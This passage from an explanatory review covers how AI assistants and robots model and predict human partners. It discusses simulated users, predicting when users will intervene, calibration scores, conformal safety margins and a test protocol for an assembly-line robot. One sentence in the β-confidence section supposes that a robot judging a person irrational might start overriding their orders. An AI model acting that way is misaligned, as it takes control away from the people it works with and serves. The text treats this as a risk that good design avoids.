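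Whether a simulated user is too capable or too cooperative seems to depend on the task. On the reading test, the models were too capable. In customer service, the real participants, like the models, had written instructions on what the customer wanted, so knowledge mattered less and real and simulated users differed mainly in behavior. In research cited by *StudentSim* (2026), teachers noticed both problems, finding simulated students too attentive and too sophisticated in their language.

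Simulated users can also make an assistant look worse than it does with real people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries try 18 of the shop tasks. They first ran each task five times with a simulated customer and sorted the tasks by success rate. On tasks that succeeded in three of the five runs (60 percent), the assistant succeeded with only 39 percent of US participants, but on tasks that failed in all five, it succeeded with 31 percent.

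Part of the second result may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. An assistant that succeeds at a task 31 percent of the time has about a 16 percent chance of failing it five times in a row (0.69⁵ ≈ 0.16). The researchers picked tasks that had failed every time with a simulated customer, so they probably included some that had failed by chance. Success on the chosen tasks started at zero, so with real users it could only stay the same or go up.

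The differences between groups are harder to dismiss. The assistant succeeded with 50.6 percent of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4 percent of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, respectively. The simulated customer's results were also a worse guide to how the assistant performed with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a designer who tested only with the simulated customer could overlook the people the assistant served worst.

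Simulated users have done better in some settings. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), language models imitated particular people using a shopping assistant. They came close to the real shoppers in task completion, purchase decisions and conversation length, but reproduced people's feelings and criticisms less well. Simulated users may therefore be good enough to test whether an assistant can complete a purchase, but not whether people find it patronising or confusing.

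### Predicting when someone will step in

An assistant can also learn from records of real users. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using a web-browsing AI agent. Each person did 10 set tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and 10 of their own. They could take over from the agent at any point.

People stepped in to correct mistakes, add preferences they hadn't mentioned, or get past parts of a website the agent couldn't handle. They fell into four groups: those who rarely intervened, those who often swapped control back and forth with the agent, those who made brief corrections and handed control back, and those who stepped in late and usually finished the task themselves.

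The researchers trained language models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the person would intervene. Training raised one model's accuracy from 23.9 to 85.3 percent, but always predicting "no" would have been just as accurate, because people intervened at only about one step in seven. The researchers' timing score is a better measure. It rewards predicting an intervention at the right step and penalises false alarms before it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained model scored 0.303, always predicting "no" scored 0, and always predicting "yes" scored 0.151. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.293 without special training, only slightly below the trained model.

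Predictions generally improved when the researchers trained a separate model for each group. The exception was the group that took over late, which had provided only 11 examples of intervention. The model for people who often swapped control predicted this group better than its own model did. An assistant that has seldom seen a user intervene may therefore do better to draw on data from other users.

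Huq and colleagues then built an agent that asked for the person's input only when it predicted they would intervene. Sixteen people rated it on six questions, covering topics including effort, control and whether the agent followed their preferences. Their ratings were on average 36.8 percent higher than those the original agent had received. The researchers call this result preliminary. Only four of the sixteen had used the original agent, and they had rated it in an earlier round.

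The new agent also interrupted people less often, which they might have liked even if its timing had been poor. Bailey and colleagues addressed this problem in their flight experiments by giving some participants help on someone else's schedule. Researchers could similarly compare the new agent with one that asks as many questions but at moments chosen for another user. If people still preferred the agent that predicted their own interventions, the benefit would come from modelling the individual.

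## Testing whether a partner model is calibrated

If an assistant predicts a 70 percent chance that its user will step in, the user's next action can't prove that prediction wrong. A tester has to collect many such predictions and compare them with what users did.

### Scoring predicted probabilities

The usual first step is a reliability diagram. The tester sorts the predictions into groups, such as those between 75 and 85 percent, and plots how often the event happened in each group against the group's average prediction. Suppose a robot predicts on 200 occasions that someone has about an 80 percent chance of finishing a step in time, and the person does so on 120 of them. The point for that group lies at 60 percent, below the diagonal where a calibrated model's points would fall. The diagram can reveal overconfidence at one probability level and underconfidence at another, but it needs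 plenty of data. With only 20 predictions of 80 percent, the observed share would have a standard deviation of 9 percentage points even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

A scoring rule reduces the predictions to one number. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The log score is Carroll and colleagues' cross-entropy, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores, and a model gets its best expected score by giving the true probability. If someone finishes in time in 90 percent of cases, the expected Brier score is 0.09 for a prediction of 90 percent, 0.13 for 70 percent and 0.10 for 100 percent.

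The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a model gives someone a 90 percent chance of finishing and they don't, the Brier score for that prediction is 0.81 and the log score is 2.3. At 99.9 percent, the Brier score rises only to about 1, but the log score triples to 6.9. The log score is therefore better for testing a robot that drops its safeguards when a prediction is nearly certain.

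### One prediction for two people

Suppose Asha and Tom attempt a step equally often, and Asha finishes in time on 90 percent of her attempts and Tom on 50 percent of his. A model that predicts 70 percent for both is perfectly calibrated on their pooled results, because 70 percent of all attempts finish in time, but it is off by 20 percentage points for each person. The table compares it with a model that predicts each person's actual rate and one that swaps the two rates.

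| Prediction for Asha | Prediction for Tom | Pooled reliability diagram | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | On the diagonal | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 50% | On the diagonal | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 90% | Far off the diagonal | 0.33 | 0.95 |

The pooled diagram shows the mix-up but can't distinguish the first two models. The Brier score can distinguish them, and the difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point error. But a tester who saw only the uniform model's 0.21 wouldn't know that 0.17 was possible. The score also depends on how predictable people are. Even a perfect model scores 0.25 for Tom, so scores are useful for comparing models of the same person but not models of different people.

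In the earlier game, the AI gains by relying on a partner only if the partner's chance of success is above 57 percent. With the uniform model, it relies on both teammates and averages 5.9 points. With the individual model, it relies on Asha but works alone when paired with Tom, which raises its average to 6.15 points.

A tester therefore has to check calibration for each person separately. The same error can occur within one person. Tom, for example, may finish in time on 80 percent of mornings but 20 percent of evenings. Nobody can check every combination of person and circumstance, so it makes sense to start with those where the difference would change what the AI does.

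### Scoring predicted times

The simplest check on predicted durations is interval coverage. If a model gives ranges that should contain the person's time in 80 percent of cases, the tester counts how often they do. If too few ranges contain it, they are too narrow or in the wrong place.

Coverage can look right even when the model captures very little about the person. The two warehouse workers usually pack a crate in 60 and 100 seconds. If each one's times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, a model that doesn't distinguish between them gives an 80 percent range of about 52 to 108 seconds. This range contains 80 percent of each worker's times, so the model passes even when each worker is checked separately. But the range is about 57 seconds wide, whereas a model that accounted for who was packing could give one about 26 seconds wide.

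The probability integral transform can show how a model's time predictions are miscalibrated. For each attempt, the tester calculates the probability the model gave to the person finishing at least as quickly as they did. If the model is right, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Bunching at both ends means the predictions were too narrow, and bunching in the middle means they were too wide. Values mostly near 1 mean the person was slower than predicted.

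When the two packers' values are pooled, they spread evenly and the uniform model looks perfectly calibrated. When the workers are checked separately, nearly all the fast worker's values lie below 0.5 and nearly all the slow worker's lie above it. The fast worker's misses are all early and the slow worker's are all late, which matters when a robot has to arrive just as they finish.

### When each person supplies little data

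One objection to checking the model separately for each person is that nobody repeats a task often enough. Tom might easily succeed in seven of ten attempts by luck, which would make the 70 percent model look right for him.

However, a tester can find out that people differ without knowing much about any one of them. Suppose 50 people make ten attempts each. If everyone's true success rate were 70 percent, the number of successes per person would have a standard deviation of about 1.4. If half were like Asha and half like Tom, it would be about 2.4. With 50 people who all had the same rate, chance would almost never produce a standard deviation that large, so ten attempts each are enough to reject the uniform model.

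To improve the estimates themselves, a model can use partial pooling, which combines a person's own record with the group's. If the person has succeeded s times in n attempts, a common estimate is

(s + km) / (n + k),

where m is the group's average rate and k is the number of attempts that the group average counts for. One way to set k is m(1 − m)/v − 1, where v is the variance of people's true rates. With Asha and Tom's average of 0.7 and variance of 0.04, k is 4.25. Someone who succeeds twice in four attempts then gets an estimate of 60 percent, and someone who succeeds ten times in 20 gets 54 percent. If people differed only half as much, k would be 20, and two successes in four would give 67 percent. The data therefore determine how far to trust an individual's record.

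A tester may also want to detect when the model is wrong about a particular person. Running an ordinary significance test after every attempt would produce too many false alarms, because each check adds another chance of one. A sequential test avoids this by starting with a value of 1 and, after each attempt, multiplying it by the probability of the result under a rival model divided by its probability under the current one. To test whether Tom's success rate is 50 percent rather than 70, the tester multiplies by 5/7 after a success and by 5/3 after a failure. If 70 percent is correct, the value has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching 20, however long the test runs.

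When Tom's true rate is 50 percent, the value typically takes 35 to 40 attempts to reach 20. For Asha, with a rival model of 90 percent, it takes a little under 30. A tester who doesn't know which way the model is wrong can average the two values, which adds about eight attempts for Tom and six for Asha. This many attempts is practical for someone who packs crates all day, but not for a pilot who may never encounter a particular failure.

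### People who change

These methods work best when a person's rate stays the same. When someone is still learning, more data doesn't necessarily correct the model. For Ana in the earlier example, a model that predicts the average of her past times overestimates her time by 24 seconds on the second attempt and by 25 seconds on the fifth.

People also change in response to the AI. In a software demonstration reported in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026), 23 people played 20 rounds of Overcooked with an agent that never changed. Team scores stayed about the same, whereas scores among 18 pairs of people rose steadily. But the people playing with the agent gradually delivered a larger share of the dishes. If the agent had learned in the first few rounds to expect its partner to leave the deliveries to it, its predictions would have become less and less accurate,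 and a designer who watched only the score would have missed the problem.

Robot planners often use conformal prediction, which turns a model's past errors into a safety margin. Suppose a robot has recorded 19 errors in predicting when people finish, and the largest is 12 seconds. If the next error comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 5 percent chance of being the largest. So a margin of 12 seconds is enough at least 95 percent of the time, whatever the shape of that distribution.

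Binny and Dixit (2025) note in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that this guarantee is an average over the recorded cases and the new one. It doesn't cover each person separately, so a 90 percent margin could be enough for one worker every time but for another only 80 percent of the time. The guarantee also fails if the margin changes what people do. If a robot starts to leave more room, people may take a different route, which makes its recorded errors out of date.

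Binny and Dixit's remedy is to repeat the calibration. The robot uses its new margin, records how others respond, calculates another margin and continues until the margin stops changing. They prove that this process settles if each change in the margin leads to a smaller change in the next one. For example, if adding 4 seconds makes people's times vary enough to need 2 more, the next corrections are 1 second and then half a second, but if it makes them vary enough to need 5 more, the margin keeps growing. In simulations with two and three agents, the method raised success rates by up to 9.6 percent over other conformal methods. With people, the corrections would also have to keep up with changes from learning and fatigue.

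Adaptive conformal methods adjust the margin after every prediction. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) uses one because these methods don't require people's behaviour to stay the same. In a simple version with a 90 percent target, the robot widens its margin by 0.9 seconds after each miss and narrows it by 0.1 seconds after each hit, so the margin stays level only with one miss for every nine hits. *CoCoNav* (2026), a method for navigating crowds, also bounds the long-run share of misses. But this bound still allows misses to cluster, perhaps at the end of each shift, when the person is tired.

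A robot can also watch for a change by comparing each new observation with those already collected, as *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) suggests. If a person's last five errors are all larger than 95 percent of their earlier ones, the person or the situation has probably changed.

### Jobs the AI never assigns

When an AI assigns the work, testers can check only its predictions about the assignments it made. Suppose 100 workers each succeed at a job 60 percent of the time, but the AI estimates 80 percent for half of them and 40 percent for the rest. It gives the job only to the first half. A tester who sees them succeed 60 percent of the time would conclude that the AI overestimates people by 20 percentage points. Subtracting 20 points from every estimate would correct the first half but lower the others from 40 to 20 percent, twice as far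 from the true rate.

Easy assignments cause a similar error. If Tom gets only the simplest steps and succeeds at 90 percent of them, the robot can infer little about how he would do on the hard ones.

To find out, the robot has to assign some jobs regardless of its estimates. It might give the person one in 20 of the jobs it would normally keep. The tester can then count each of these results 20 times when calculating how well the model does across all the jobs. Collecting 30 such results takes 600 jobs, and the method is acceptable only where a failure does little harm. The minimum share of turns that Claure and colleagues guaranteed to weaker players would provide similar evidence without a separate experiment.

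### Lowering confidence when predictions fail

A robot moving near people may not be able to wait for 30 observations. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe a robot that becomes less certain as soon as its predictions fail. It uses the Boltzmann model, but treats β as a measure of how well the model explains the person rather than how rational the person is.

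The robot considers about ten values of β and uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities after each movement. A simplified case with two values, 4 and 0.1, shows how quickly this changes its predictions. The two values start out equally likely, and at each step the person makes either the move the model rates best or one worth 1 point less. After five best-rated moves in a row, the robot gives a 96 percent chance that the next move will be the best-rated one. One lower-rated move reduces this to 74 percent, and a second reduces it to 54. Like TALENTS, Fisac and colleagues' robot lets the probabilities drift slowly back towards equality.

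They recorded 16 people walking in three situations, 48 walks in all, and replayed the recordings to a simulated drone. They compared this drone, which adapted how much it trusted its model, with one that always trusted its model and one that never did. When people walked straight to a goal the drones knew about, all three did about equally well. When people stepped round a coffee spill that the drones didn't know about, the adaptive drone generally stayed further from them and still reached its destination sooner than the others. When people walked to a goal the drones didn't know about, the adaptive drone kept about the same distance as the others but finished several seconds faster.

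The walkers in the recordings couldn't react to the drone, and the method assumes that people don't. The researchers also didn't test whether the method's stated risks were calibrated. The drone accepts a path if the estimated chance of a collision is at most 1 percent, but it uses the risk at the most dangerous moment as its estimate for the whole path. If a path had ten independent moments with a 1 percent risk each, the total risk would be nearly 10 percent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and rely on the drone to replan as the person moves.

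Lowering β, the robot's confidence in its model of a person, also doesn't identify what the model got wrong. Someone who always walks at half the expected speed is easy to predict, but with a low β the robot treats their movements as random. Fisac and colleagues handle pace separately, by keeping a running average of the person's recent walking speed. They treat a low β as a fault in the model rather than in the person, which is safer. A robot that can't explain someone's behaviour should keep its distance, but it may start overriding their orders if it concludes that they are irrational.

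In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) estimate the person's goal and the robot's confidence together. Someone in a shop might walk directly to the checkout but wander on the way to the shelves, so the robot keeps a separate set of confidence values for each goal. By simulating many possible paths in parallel on a graphics processor, it can update its predictions 125 times a second. The researchers tested the method on a real robot moving among several people. In earlier work, slow predictions had forced robots to move slowly and consider at most two people.

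A walking person provides new evidence many times a second, but a step on an assembly line can take minutes. A robot working there would need to watch what happens within each step to notice unexpected behavior in time.

### Unit tests for difficult partners

A model may pass all these checks and still fail in a situation the test didn't include. Boeing's simulator tests, for example, left out the alarms. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) adapt the software engineering practice of writing short tests for unusual inputs. They put Overcooked agents into situations where the right response is clear. If a partner stands still or acts at random, the agent should take over the partner's jobs. If the partner blocks the onion supply, the agent should use an onion from the counter, and if the agent is in the partner's way, it should move.

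None of the agents the researchers trained by trial and error scored above 65 percent. A planner they designed by hand scored 86 percent on tests of unusual kitchens and 95 percent on tests of unusual partners, so high scores were possible.

Changes to training often affected the test score and the average reward differently. Starting practice games from situations in recordings of people made agents more robust, but their average reward stayed the same or fell. Training with a mixture of two kinds of human proxy raised the average reward but barely changed the test score. Knott and colleagues think the reward rose because the partners used to measure it were the same kind of mixture.

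The researchers first tried testing with people, but people's behaviour varied so much that they would have needed a huge sample. They also couldn't get enough recordings from each person to build individual models. Unit tests avoid both problems, but they cover only the failures a designer has thought of. The published set includes partners who stop but none who does everything correctly at half speed, which would be easy to add. A tester could also record the agent's predictions during each test, since an agent may take over from a motionless partner while still expecting that partner to move at any moment.

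### Proxies, cross-play and matched speeds

Human proxies can supply thousands of games, but a model calibrated on them may not be calibrated on people. Simmons and colleagues' constrained partners varied too little in how long, on average, they held down the main engine. The standard deviation of their averages was 49 milliseconds, compared with 171 for people. If both followed bell curves, a range wide enough to cover 80 percent of the proxies would cover only about 29 percent of people, even if it were centred on the human average.

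Researchers usually use cross-play to learn which agent will work best with people, but Simmons and colleagues note that researchers rarely test whether the rankings carry over to human partners. Their own planned study will test this. Even a correct ranking wouldn't show that the agents' predictions were calibrated, since the best of four agents could still predict that everyone will finish ten seconds earlier than they do. Proxies are more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. They can easily make a test too easy, as the overly cooperative simulated customers did.

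Experiments with people can also hide the problem they are meant to study. In their test of TALENTS, Li and colleagues slowed the agents to the speed of average human players. This was reasonable because a very fast agent could do most of the work itself and make every method look alike, but it removed the usual mismatch between a fast AI and a slower person. People who are slower or faster than average would still differ from the agent in speed, but the experiment used only one agent speed, so it couldn't measure the effect of that difference. The results therefore show how well TALENTS handles partners' strategies at roughly equal speed, not how well it would work if it acted five times as fast as its partner.

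A better experiment would first measure each person's pace when working alone, then run the same agent at half that pace, the same pace, and several times that pace. If one method wins at equal speed but loses when the agent is much faster, its partner model probably handles strategy better than timing.

### What capability studies report

Research on inferring people's capabilities usually measures accuracy. Tisnikar and colleagues, for example, score their method by the share of its yes-or-no answers that are wrong. If a person can chop vegetables, estimates of 51 and 99 percent both count as correct, although their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.0001. A careful robot should rely on the person only when the estimate is 99 percent.

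The researchers could check calibration with their existing data. They know the players' limits because they set them, so they could group the estimates near 70 percent and see whether about 70 percent of those capabilities were present. But the game imposed only three patterns of limits, so good calibration there might not carry over to people with real impairments.

TALENTS comes even closer to such a check because it calculates a log score for each strategy after every action to decide which one its partner is following. The published results include team scores and people's ratings but not these log scores, so readers can't tell whether the agent did well because its predictions were good.

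Researchers who predict where people's bodies will be do report coverage. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) calibrates its estimates of body position to 99.99 percent confidence and tests how often the resulting regions contain the person. The regions' median volume is 7.6 times smaller than that of regions based on an international safety standard, so the coverage doesn't come just from making them huge. But to confirm 99.99 percent coverage from data alone with 95 percent confidence, a tester would need about 30,000 independent cases, even with no misses.

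### A test protocol

Suppose a company wants to test a robot that fetches parts for people on an assembly line and predicts when they will finish each step. A practical test could go as follows:

1. Before each attempt, record the robot's probability that the person will finish within the time allowed, along with a 90 percent range for how long they will take. Don't change the model during the test.
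2. Recruit 40 people whose data the designers haven't used, including slow workers, beginners and people with limited reach. Have each do the step 30 times, spread over several days so that one bad afternoon doesn't decide the result.
3. Measure each person's pace alone, then vary the robot's speed around it. Where a failure would be harmless, assign some jobs at random instead of by the robot's estimates.
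4. Calculate Brier and log scores for the robot's model, for a model that treats everyone alike, and for a partially pooled record of each person's results. If the robot's model can't beat the pooled record, use the simpler method.
5. Check coverage and the probability integral transform for each person. A correct 90 percent range should miss about three of 30 attempts. By chance alone, about one person in 40 will have seven or more misses. If five people do, the model is almost certainly wrong about some of them.
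6. Compare the first ten attempts with the last ten, the start of a shift with the end, and quiet periods with those when several things go wrong at once.
7. Have a trained actor stop without warning, work correctly at half speed, refuse one part of the job, or switch roles halfway through. Count how many predictions the robot gets wrong before it lowers its confidence.
8. Once the robot is in use, run a sequential test for each person. If the alarm sounds, go back to a standard time allowance that covers slow workers until the model has been recalibrated. Repeat the whole test whenever an update changes how the robot behaves, because people will change how they work with it.
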